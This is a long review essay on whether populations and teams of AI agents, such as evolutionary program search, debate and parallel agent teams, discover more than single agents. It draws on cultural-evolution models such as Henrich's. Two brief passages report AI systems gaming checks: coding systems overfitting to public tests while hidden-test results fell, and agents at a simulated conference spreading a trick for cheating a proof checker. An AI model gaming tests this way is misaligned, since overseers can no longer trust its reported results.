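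These islands preserve variety by protecting programs from competition, rather than using competition to create variety as Malthusian reinforcement learning does. A program's score in FunSearch doesn't depend on how many near-copies of it exist, so a strategy doesn't become less rewarding as it spreads. Some genetic algorithms do penalize crowding, by dividing each solution's score by the number of similar solutions. Ten near-copies that each score 100 would then count as 10 each, and an unusual program that scores 30 would beat them all. The achievements of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are therefore better evidence that keeping lines of work separate helps than that crowding does.

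### Whether the population is needed

Researchers can test what islands contribute by removing them, but there is little evidence so far. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports such a test on a problem related to cap sets. The full system, FunSearch, found a set of the maximum size in two of five runs, while a version with a single island found large sets but never one of the maximum size. Even if islands made no difference, there would be a 22 per cent chance that both successes fell among the full system's five runs. FunSearch's results also vary a lot from run to run. Only 4 of 140 attempts found the 512-point cap set, so an even chance of finding it would require about 24 attempts.

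The population as a whole seems to have mattered more. In the same test, FunSearch did much worse when the language model was given only the original program each time. AlphaEvolve also did much worse without earlier programs to build on, but its developers didn't report a test that removed only the islands or niches. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind and credits niches and the migration of programs between islands with helping it surpass AlphaEvolve. A simple version of CodeEvolve needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system at packing 26 circles into a square.

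Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found much less benefit from such machinery. They compared ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system, with two simple methods. One generates many separate programs with a language model and keeps the best. The other generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, and generates another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs as it searches. With $20 per problem, separate attempts matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and repeated batches did so on six. When each method was limited to 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems.

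The second method still has a population, because new programs build on old ones, so these results are evidence against elaborate selection more than against keeping a varied collection. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so a population may be more useful in longer searches.

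Better language models may also have reduced the need for evolution. FunSearch relied on a small, fast model and about a million attempts, whereas the simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stronger model may be able to write a program in one attempt that a weaker model would have to build up gradually.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs of four such systems, including ShinkaEvolve. Each run lasted 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Most of the other rounds went into branches that did not lead to the best program. Those branches may still have influenced it in ways that a count of direct ancestors misses, because such systems often show the model programs other than the one it is editing.

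About 30 per cent of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had previously deleted. Many of their changes adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise its score. Pelleriti and colleagues also checked contest programs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30 per cent of the problems tried. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

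Changing the problem can help more than changing the population of programs. On one mathematical problem where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known result from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested also reached 0.3521. They then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider range of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. They also cite *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and found that a good formulation, or a hint about a relevant theorem, could decide whether it improved on a known result or got stuck. In all these cases, people chose the formulation, and competition among the programs could not have changed it.

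## Whether machines that learn from each other build up a culture

The people who reformulated those problems used mathematics that others had invented, written down and taught over centuries. Such knowledge is an example of cumulative culture, because no one person could have invented all of it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues consider cumulative culture the mechanism that makes innovation in human technology compound. If machines could build up their own culture, each generation would start from the discoveries of the one before and might produce data that no earlier generation could have.

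Copying alone isn't enough to build up a culture. If a whole class copies the best pupil's essay, the average essay improves but the best one doesn't. Knowledge accumulates only if some people try variations, others pick out the better ones, and the group keeps those accurately enough to build on them. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* shows how this works among people who can reuse each other's code. Entrants mostly copied the best program so far and changed a little of it. Every entry after the first contained at least one line from an earlier entry, and only 3.8 per cent of entries were at least half new. Half of all entries scored above 0.9 for similarity to the current leader, on a scale from 0 to 1.

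### When copying doesn't help

In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can spread through a population without making it any more successful. Suppose that the right behaviour is worth 10, and that people can always find it for themselves with effort that costs 4, which leaves them with 6. Copying a random member of the previous generation costs nothing, but there is a 10 per cent chance that conditions have changed and the old behaviour no longer works. The first person to copy earns 9 on average, so copying spreads. As it does, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may already be out of date. If q is the share of people who copy, the share of copiers who get it right, s, settles where

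s = 0.9[(1 − q) + qs]

When five sixths of the population copy, s is 0.6. Copiers then earn 6, the same as everyone else, so copying stops spreading. Everyone also earned 6 before anybody copied, so copying has not raised average earnings. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes the same result in Rogers' simulations, where stable mixtures of copiers and individual learners did no better than individual learners alone. If everyone copied, nobody would discover that conditions had changed, and s would fall to zero.

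According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, culture raises a population's success only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. One way is to copy first and work things out only when the copied behaviour fails. In the example, people who did this would lose 4 to individual learning only a tenth of the time and earn 9.6 on average. But they would have to notice when the copied behaviour had failed, and AI systems have the same difficulty judging results.

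Copying can also save effort because others have already discarded some of the bad behaviours. In 2010, Luke Rendell and colleagues published the results of a computer tournament between 104 strategies. In each round, an agent could try a new behaviour, observe another agent's, or earn a reward by using one it knew. The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observing. This worked because agents mostly used the best behaviours they knew, so an observer saw few bad ones. However, the strategies that did best in competition tended to do worse when every agent used them, because too few agents discovered anything new.

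It is less clear whether people fall into this trap. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes the evidence as mixed, although in several experiments people explored less when they could watch others. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups have found that people copy less than they should.

### Why the size of the group might matter

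Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how a skill can improve even though most people copy it badly. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. The most common result is worse than the original by an amount a, but results vary, and a few learners do better than the original through luck or experiment. The amount of variation is b. Henrich assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. It has two useful properties:

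- The average result is 0.577b higher than the most common one.
- The best of N results is, on average, b ln N higher than the average.

The best person in one generation is therefore b ln N above that generation's average, and the next generation's average is a − 0.577b below that person. The average skill changes by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

It grows only if N is larger than e^(a/b − 0.577). The critical population is about 616 learners if a is seven times b, about 1,674 if it is eight times b, and about 4,550 if it is nine times b. A larger group makes more attempts, so its best attempt is better, even though no individual learns any better. Greater variation helps too, even when it comes from mistakes, because the next generation copies only the best result.

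Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost some of their technology. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Bone tools became rarer from about 8,000 years ago and eventually disappeared from the archaeological record. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had most of these and hundreds more. Henrich estimated that 800 to 1,000 Tasmanians were learning from one another.

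If isolation reduced a network of 4,000 learners to 800, a skill with a ratio of 8 would go from gaining 0.87b per generation to losing 0.74b. A simpler skill with a ratio of 7 would still improve, though more slowly. This fits evidence that Tasmanians kept refining some stone tools as they lost more complicated ones.

### Criticism and tests of the model

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object that people in small societies often learn from their parents rather than from the best expert. In their simulations, group size had no effect on skill if everyone copied a parent or the most common behaviour. They also argue that people could make up for losing gifted members by practising more, and that a group whose fishing nets got worse might keep using them or trade for food, whereas Henrich assumes it would switch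 to something simpler.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original paper had already considered parents. If people copy the best expert a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula becomes

p[−a + b(0.577 + ln N)]

Progress is slower, but the critical population stays the same unless p is zero. The new formula rests on the generous assumption that copying a parent causes no loss on average. If it caused as much loss as copying an expert, and half the learners copied experts, the critical population would roughly double, because those learners alone would have to maintain the skill. The conclusion would still hold. Henrich and colleagues also cite evidence that people learn first from their parents and later from others who are more successful.

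They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on it. That is reasonable as far as the theory is concerned, but the original example is still open to dispute.

Comparisons between societies have given conflicting results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) cites evidence against such a relationship in societies that don't produce food. Henrich and colleagues respond that census size is the wrong measure, because members of small bands may learn from many neighbouring bands. The result also depends on how complexity is defined. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*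 (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) replaced Henrich's definition with one based on how much a technology's parts depend on one another, and population size then had a much smaller effect.

Laboratory experiments let researchers choose the group's size. Maxime Derex and colleagues ran one in 2013 with 366 male students, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Players saw how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net in a computer game, then tried to copy or improve on them. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that larger groups developed more effective designs.

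Andersson and Read reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the right level of analysis depends on the question. For example, a large group might produce a better net than a small one even if many of its members draw bad nets. Henrich's model depends on the best net, since that is the one people copy next. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, also found an effect of group size when 80 participants solved jigsaw puzzles. These experiments support the idea that having more people to copy helps, but the groups were far too small to test whether skills decline below a critical population of hundreds.

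A developer can copy a neural network exactly, which makes both a and b zero in the model. The average skill then never declines, even in a population of one, but it never improves either. Machines can therefore retain skills far more easily than people, but they still need a source of useful variation to improve. A thousand copies of one language model may provide much less variation than a thousand people, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

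### From more people to more inventions

Leibo and colleagues combine the effects of group size and crowding. In their account, crowding in a growing population pushes people to find new ways of living. People are good at copying, so a useful invention spreads and allows the population to grow further. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill by accident, for instance when the only master of a craft dies. The cycle continues until the population reaches the limit its environment can support and no further invention can raise that limit.

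*Greater than the sum of its parts?* models part of this cycle, in which inventions can raise the number of people the environment supports. Separate populations also exchange inventions through migration and combine them into new ones. A small increase in population can then cause a disproportionately large increase in inventions. In Henrich's model, by contrast, doubling the population adds only 0.69b to each generation's progress. Running more AI agents may therefore be much more valuable if they can combine many different discoveries than if they mainly refine one skill, in which case the returns diminish quickly.

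A population of AI agents, however, needs more computing power rather than more food to grow, and somebody has to provide it. The cycle would therefore need agents whose discoveries pay for more computers or make existing ones more efficient. AlphaEvolve produced a small efficiency gain of this kind when it cut the training time of Gemini models by 1 per cent.

### Agents that learn from experts

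Early work on social learning in machines mostly tested whether agents could learn from others who already knew the task. In 2021, Kamal Ndousse and colleagues placed reinforcement-learning agents in small grid worlds with experts who knew the right order in which to visit a set of goals. Ordinary agents generally failed to learn from the experts. The researchers then trained agents to also predict what they would see next, which helped them notice what the experts were doing. These agents learned to follow experts, and could do so in new worlds. Agents that trained partly with experts and partly alone did better by themselves than agents that had always trained alone.

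In 2023, Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind described agents that could watch an expert, sometimes a human player, follow a route through an unfamiliar three-dimensional world, and then repeat the route after the expert had left. Cumulative culture needs this kind of fast and fairly faithful transmission. But the expert already knew the route. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that such social learning doesn't lead to compounding innovation, because the behaviour must already be in the data the agent learns from.

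SAPIENS, a 2022 project by Eleni Nisioti and colleagues, studied groups in which no agent began as an expert. The agents combined items into new ones, which they could combine further, and shared records of their experience. The researchers varied who shared with whom. On tasks with many possible paths, including some that looked promising but led nowhere, groups with changing connections reached the most advanced items. In these groups, agents worked separately or in small clusters for a while and then exchanged results with others. When everyone shared everything, agents were more likely to settle on the same path too early. Sharing helped less when there was only one clear path.

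In these tasks, full sharing improved retention but reduced variation. The best arrangement seems to depend on the task, however. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite research in which decentralised networks helped groups solve problems together, while centralised ones helped them innovate and act collectively. SAPIENS had a fixed set of possible combinations, so its agents could accumulate discoveries only until they had found every combination.

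### A group of models that checks its own work

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, tried to combine variation, selection and retention in a group of language models. The title refers to a ratchet, a device that can turn forwards but not back. The system, POLIS, used four models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. In each round:

1. A generator produces mathematics problems. They get harder when the models solve more than a target share, and easier when the models solve fewer or start to do badly on separate test problems.
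2. Each model writes its own solutions.
3. The other models check each solution, and POLIS discards it unless they all approve.
4. The models compare the approved solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best ones go into a shared memory of limited size.
5. Once 1,024 approved solutions have accumulated, every model trains on solutions from the memory.

The last step lets the models retain what the group has found. A model with access to the memory could look up a solution, but after training it may be able to apply the same method to a new problem.

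The third step uses no answer key, so its value depends on the checkers making different mistakes. Suppose that half of all solutions are right, and that each checker approves 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. With one checker, 73 per cent of approved solutions would be right. Requiring approval from three independent checkers would raise this to 95 per cent, although POLIS would also discard nearly half of the right solutions. If all three checkers made identical mistakes, it would stay at 73 per cent. This explanation fits Zhuang's finding that a mixed group improved faster and reached a higher level than groups of models of similar size.

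The table shows average scores on two sets of mathematics problems, a science test, and a mathematics contest. The middle column gives the best result from six methods that train a model without a group.

| Model | Before | Best method without a group | POLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

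On these tests, later generations surpassed the best earlier one. Qwen and Phi both finished above the starting score of Gemma, the strongest model at the outset, and Gemma improved too, so the weaker models were not just catching up with Gemma.

Zhuang also removed parts of the system one at a time. The full system raised the four models' average score from 41.5 to 54.8. Without retraining, the average reached 45.5; without the comparison for clarity, 47.8; and without the shared memory, 49.6. Without the checks, the group kept solutions whether or not they were correct, and the average fell to 37.8, below where the models had started.

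However, POLIS is a limited example of cumulative culture. Scores rose over successive rounds but eventually levelled off. Gemma's score on the 30-problem contest rose from 7.0 to 10.2 per cent, or about one more problem. Zhuang doesn't report how much the results varied between runs, or test whether the models could already have solved the same problems with many attempts. Much of the gain might therefore come from making existing abilities more reliable, as often happens when models train on verified answers. Zhuang also doesn't show that POLIS and the solitary methods used the same amount of computing.

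Zhuang warns that training every model on the same memory could make them more alike. This would reduce the variety of solutions and make the checkers more likely to share mistakes. Training that preserves one generation's discoveries could therefore make it harder for the next generation to find anything new.

### Chains, groups and networks of language models

Without selection, text passed from one model to the next won't necessarily improve. In 2024, Jérémy Perez and colleagues had language models play a version of the telephone game, in which each model rewrote or continued the previous one's text. Properties such as length and tone often drifted towards particular values, whatever the original text was like. The drift was stronger when the instructions gave the models more freedom. People also distort stories when they retell them, but they can compare several versions and keep the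 best, which the models in these chains couldn't do.

In the same year, Nisioti and colleagues tested groups of language models on *Little Alchemy 2*, a game about combining items. As in SAPIENS, groups with changing connections did better than groups in which every model shared with every other. In this game, a model can do better than random guessing by using its knowledge of the world, for instance that fire and clay make a brick. The models were therefore partly rediscovering things they had already learned from human culture.

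Large networks of agents haven't yet provided better evidence of accumulation. The agents on MoltBook seldom replied to one another. Those at Paglieri and colleagues' simulated conference readily copied each other, but what they copied included the trick for cheating the proof checker.

A stronger test would follow a group over many generations, replacing some of its members with new models that had access to the group's shared knowledge. If the newcomers solved problems that no earlier member could solve, even with many attempts, the group would have accumulated knowledge. Repeating the test without the shared knowledge would show how much of the newcomers' success came from their own ability.

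### Whether AI narrows human culture

Even if machines never build up a culture of their own, they could change the human culture that supplies their training data. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) apply Henrich's model to people who use generative AI. They distinguish people who ask AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves from people who let AI do most of it. They assume that both uses make typical results better and more alike, and that letting AI do most of the work has the stronger effect.

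In one comparison, asking AI for suggestions reduces the typical shortfall (a) by 20 per cent and the variation (b) by 5 per cent. Letting AI do the work halves both. The table applies these reductions to Henrich's formula for a group of 1,000 learners, starting from a = 7 and b = 1.

| Use of AI | Average result compared with the person copied | Change in the group's average per generation |
|---|---|---|
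| None | −6.42 | +0.48 |
| For suggestions | −5.05 | +1.51 |
| To do most of the work | −3.21 | +0.24 |

Each person gets the best immediate result by letting AI do the work, but the group then improves most slowly. The typical result gets better, which helps the individual, but results vary less, so the next generation has fewer outstanding ones to benefit from. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, people who let AI do the work were ahead at first, but those who asked it for suggestions overtook them after 18 generations. The loss can be greater in larger groups. Compared with using no AI, letting AI do the work would reduce progress per generation by about 2.5 in a group of 100,000 learners, but by only 0.24 in a group of 1,000.

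This resembles Rogers' paradox, because a habit that benefits each person spreads even though it doesn't help the group. Zhong and colleagues found that letting AI do the work always won over asking it for suggestions when everyone could learn from everyone else. Asking for suggestions could win if people learned mainly from their own group, with more than about 90 per cent of their contacts inside it. A group that preserved its variety then had time to pull ahead, and others copied its habits. Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some boundaries between organisations and developing specialised models trained on different data.

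The result depends heavily on how much AI reduces variation. If letting AI do the work halved the typical shortfall but reduced variation by only 30 per cent, the group in the table would improve by 1.74 per generation, faster than with either alternative. Zhong and colleagues cite evidence that language models' writing is less varied than people's, but they chose the exact reductions for illustration. They also acknowledge that Henrich's model has little direct validation, and that people might use AI to try ideas faster, which could offset some of the lost variety.

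Some AI systems add variety instead, as AlphaZero did with its unexpected chess sacrifices. Zhong and colleagues expect AI to help most in areas like chess, with a definite goal and a clear measure of success. They are more concerned about open-ended work such as art and writing, where progress may depend on trying something that seems unlikely based on existing examples.

If people's writing does become more alike, models that train on it will have fewer unusual ideas to learn from. Filtering out text written entirely by AI wouldn't supply the ideas that people never had because they started from a model's suggestion. The slowdown that Zhong and colleagues predict would appear only after many rounds of people copying and improving on one another's work, but the experiments they cite mostly measure a single piece of work.

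## Whether many agents discover more than one agent with the same compute

A group of agents usually uses more compute than a single agent, so it can do better simply by making more attempts. To show that interaction helps, an experiment has to find that the group beats a single agent that uses the same compute for separate attempts and keeps the best one.

### What a team has to beat

Suppose that an agent solves a problem 20 per cent of the time. If it makes five independent attempts, and a perfect verifier picks out any correct answer, its chance of success is

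1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 0.67

If one agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time, at least one of five agents working independently will succeed about 67 per cent of the time. A team of five that succeeds 60 per cent of the time therefore does worse than five agents that never communicate, even though its success rate is three times that of a single agent.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of succeeding. An agent that always solves one problem in five and never solves the others also averages 20 per cent, but extra attempts won't help it. Researchers therefore have to run the attempts to find out how much they add.

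Without a verifier, an agent can take a vote among its own answers. If its wrong answers are always the same, the majority of five answers is right 68 per cent of the time when each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only 6 per cent of the time when each has a 20 per cent chance.

A fair comparison between agents that communicate and agents that work separately should match their total compute, not just their number, because agents that communicate also use compute to read each other's messages. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) had five copies of a model debate for three rounds. Each copy answered a question, then revised its answer twice after reading the others'. Their 15 answers used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers, so a fair comparison would allow 22 separate attempts.

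### Debates about questions with fixed answers

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives figures from Choi and colleagues (2025), who tested debate on 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent. A simple vote among the five agents' first answers used less compute than the debate and was right 74.7 per cent of the time.

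A team's advantage over a single answer often disappears when the team is compared with repeated sampling. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer and the researchers had also tried repeated sampling. The advantage disappeared in 53 of them. The nine studies aren't a random selection, since six were designed to test teams sceptically. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate beat a single answer on three of four tests, but it didn't beat a vote among nine separate answers on any of them.

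Agents in a debate tend to give in to one another. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment on the exam-style test MMLU-Pro, all five debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five separate answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that teams of ten identical small models adopted the most common answer up to 85.5 per cent of the time. Some agents also corrected their mistakes in response to good arguments, but voting did at least as well with the same compute.

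Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. With similar compute, voting scored 68.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, debate scored 70.0 per cent, and a mixture of agents, in which models combine earlier answers in several stages, scored 71.4 per cent. The test used 1,000 questions, so each score has a margin of error of almost 3 points, but the comparison is somewhat more precise because every method answered the same questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that a mixture of agents scored 7.2 points below voting on the same test. The two studies used different models and measured compute differently, one by estimated computing time and the other by tokens.

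Tran and Kiela (2026) explain why debate may add little here in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. By the data-processing inequality, agents that all start with the same question and text can't add information about the answer by exchanging messages. Tran and Kiela tested questions that require several facts, such as where the director of a film went to school. When a single agent had as many thinking tokens as a whole team, it did best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for either to reason properly.

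A real model can still miss things in a long text, so Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a single agent has trouble using all the text it is given. The argument also doesn't apply when agents have different information.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by having five agents choose between four candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong candidate, while facts that only some of them had favoured the right one. Agents that debated chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent for a vote among separate agents that used about as many tokens. But guessing would have scored 25 per cent, and a single agent with all the facts scored 92.5 per cent. Different knowledge helps a team only if its members share it, and all five agents mentioned everything that only they knew in just 6 per cent of cases.

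### Dividing up longer tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison of teams on practical tasks, covering 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The separate agents in the table worked without communicating, and the system joined their outputs together. The last column shows the best of three kinds of communicating team. Some figures in the middle column are derived from published percentage changes.

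| Task | Single agent | Separate agents | Best communicating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 57% | 17% | 35% |

Teams helped most with financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. Agents working separately achieved 20 of the 28 points gained, so most of the benefit came from parallel work and less from exchange or coordination.

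In *Minecraft*, each step depended on the one before. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both tasks were trivial, and used up its budget on messages. Across all tasks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3 per cent. Using a team tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

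This comparison is still not quite fair. Kim and colleagues gave both sides the same maximum number of steps, but the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, and the single agent didn't get several attempts. Correcting for this would make the teams' losses worse and might reduce their gain in finance.

In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) controlled the budget more carefully by giving a single agent and a team the same number of model calls to search for better instructions. The team had a planner, an agent that acted and a critic, and every agent used the same small model. The team then completed 103 of 134 simulated household tasks and the single agent 101, but the team needed 1.8 times as many calls per task. The planner and critic had almost no effect because the search had left their instructions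 blank, so giving copies of one model different job titles evidently doesn't give them different abilities.

### Sharing discoveries during a search

The best results for teams come from long searches in which a program scores every attempt. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared a log of what they had tried and found. The researchers told them to start with different approaches and to copy another agent only if its results were clearly better.

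Five communicating agents solved 8.0 per cent of the games, compared with 2.2 per cent for the best of five separate agents. The team used nearly twice as many tokens, so a fairer comparison is with about ten separate agents. Even 13 separate agents solved only 4.7 per cent, and it took 33 to match the team.

The gain came from only four of the 25 games. On one, the team succeeded in 65 per cent of its 20 attempts, whereas a single agent failed all 64 times. The single agent's true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6 per cent, in which case at least one of ten separate agents would succeed 37 per cent of the time. The team's advantage on this game is therefore unlikely to be luck. However, newer models solve these games easily, so the advantage may only appear on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

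Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found similar gains across a set of 12 tasks, including writing fast code and checking mathematical proofs by computer. They compared ten teams of ten agents with 100 separate agents, with every agent working for 12 hours. The teams did better on 10 of the 12 tasks. On one proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

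They explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores about

μ + σa_N

where a_N is 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying points in a network, separate agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The measured gap was slightly larger. Having fewer attempts costs the teams relatively little, because going from 10 attempts to 100 adds less than one standard deviation to the best score.

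Wang and colleagues found that a single team of 100 agents did worse than ten separate teams on all four tasks where they compared the two. Large groups tend to settle on one solution, as the agents in SAPIENS did when everyone shared everything. Adding a manager to assign the work also made teams perform worse. The best arrangement seems to be small groups that share ideas among themselves but don't know what the other groups are doing.

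Wang and colleagues counted agents and hours rather than tokens, so the teams may have used more or less computation than the separate agents. In another test, teams using a 27-billion-parameter model beat five attempts by the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks at the same cost.

### Why exchange helps in some cases

Agents in a search try different things, so each learns something the others don't know, whereas agents in a debate start with the same information and mostly exchange opinions about it. If one agent in a search finds out what a button does in a game, the others can use the discovery immediately and check from the score whether it works. A team's members can build on each other's progress, while separate agents have to make every discovery themselves. But when Park and colleagues tested agents on a set of computer tasks where they couldn't reliably measure their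 progress, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts.

Sharing also avoids repeated work. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents tried separately to improve a small language model's training. Five found the same first improvement within two experiments each, and the group spent about a third of its budget on duplicates. This wasn't a controlled comparison with a team.

A single agent could get some of these benefits by taking notes on each attempt and reading them before the next, so separate attempts that all start from nothing are not the strongest baseline. Wang and colleagues tested a related alternative on the network task. Letting one agent work for 12 hours instead of six raised its average score by only 0.7 points, while using two communicating agents, each working for six hours, raised it by 5.4. Agents often get stuck in one line of thought, so the second agent may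 have helped partly by making a fresh start.

Communication between agents doesn't always help, even when a program can score the results. In *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026), agents searched for formulas that fit scientific data. Dividing a fixed number of model calls among more separate searches produced the largest gains. Adding communication had no clear benefit, and passing messages around a ring made the results worse. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that a communicating team outperformed separate agents by 13 per cent on one programming problem but did slightly worse on another. The teams also stopped making much progress after a while unless their agents periodically discarded what they had been working on.

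Some gains attributed to cooperation may come from searching more widely. Park and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic in which coordinated agents found more security flaws than agents working separately, but also used more tokens and looked in more places. In the places both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Coordination may have helped the agents decide where to look, but not to find flaws there with fewer tokens.

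Whether a second agent helps also depends on how the task is divided. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs along with proofs that they work, using agents that split each proof into smaller goals. Spending more compute on one copy of this system worked better than running two separate copies until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. For an agent working through a problem in sequence, a second attempt became worthwhile after only about 22 calls.

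### What produced the new data in recent discoveries

AI systems have made more impressive discoveries than those in these experiments, but it is harder to tell what interaction between agents contributed. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, all written by a model it hasn't released. Genewein and colleagues say they came from a single batch. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For these, the new data came from the model's search and the proof checker, as with AlphaProof. People still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, but they don't have to trust the model's reasoning.

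Mathematicians need to read the other manuscripts, which OpenAI warns could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The number of manuscripts isn't evidence that agents cooperated, because one model could have written all of them in separate runs. Without access to the model, outsiders can't compare how it performs with and without communication between agents.

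Google's AI co-scientist, which Juraj Gottweis and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies more openly on interaction between agents. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates, and gives each a rating like a chess player's. Other agents combine and improve the highest-rated ones. Researchers have used the system to look for new uses for existing drugs and have tested some of its suggestions on leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

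The tournament doesn't show that a hypothesis is true. If the ranking agent is biased toward fashionable explanations, more matches will only make those explanations more certain to win. The new information about the drugs came from testing them on leukaemia cells. The tournament chose which drugs to test, which is valuable because laboratory work is slow. A fair test of the tournament would compare its choices with those of a single model that used the same amount of compute to write and rank its own proposals.

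One of the system's best-known successes also looks less independent than it first did. The system suggested how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and its answer matched an unpublished discovery by José Penadés's group at Imperial College London. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the system had access to an earlier paper by the group that contained an important part of the answer. The system still had to combine the information, but the data came largely from people's experiments.

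### When interaction becomes training data

The co-scientist's agents pass on what they learn by adding it to one another's instructions, and the teams in the search experiments shared their findings through logs and forums. Neither method changed the underlying models, so a new team without those records would have to start again. The social theory's stronger claim is that agents' interactions can supply data from which they keep learning. Testing that claim requires training models on the results of their interactions.

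Evidence of this kind is limited. Language models have improved through self-play, and the models in POLIS improved by training on solutions that their peers had approved. In 2025, Vighnesh Subramaniam and colleagues trained several copies of one model on their own debates. Some copies specialised in producing answers and others in criticising them. The group kept improving over several rounds of training, while a single model trained on its own answers soon stopped improving. But the group had several sets of parameters to train, so it had more capacity and used more compute than the single model.

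These studies mostly used small models and tasks such as mathematics, programming and simple games. Zhuang didn't establish that the POLIS comparison used equal compute either. The studies therefore show that models can learn from interaction, but not that interaction is a better source of training data than the same number of separate attempts.

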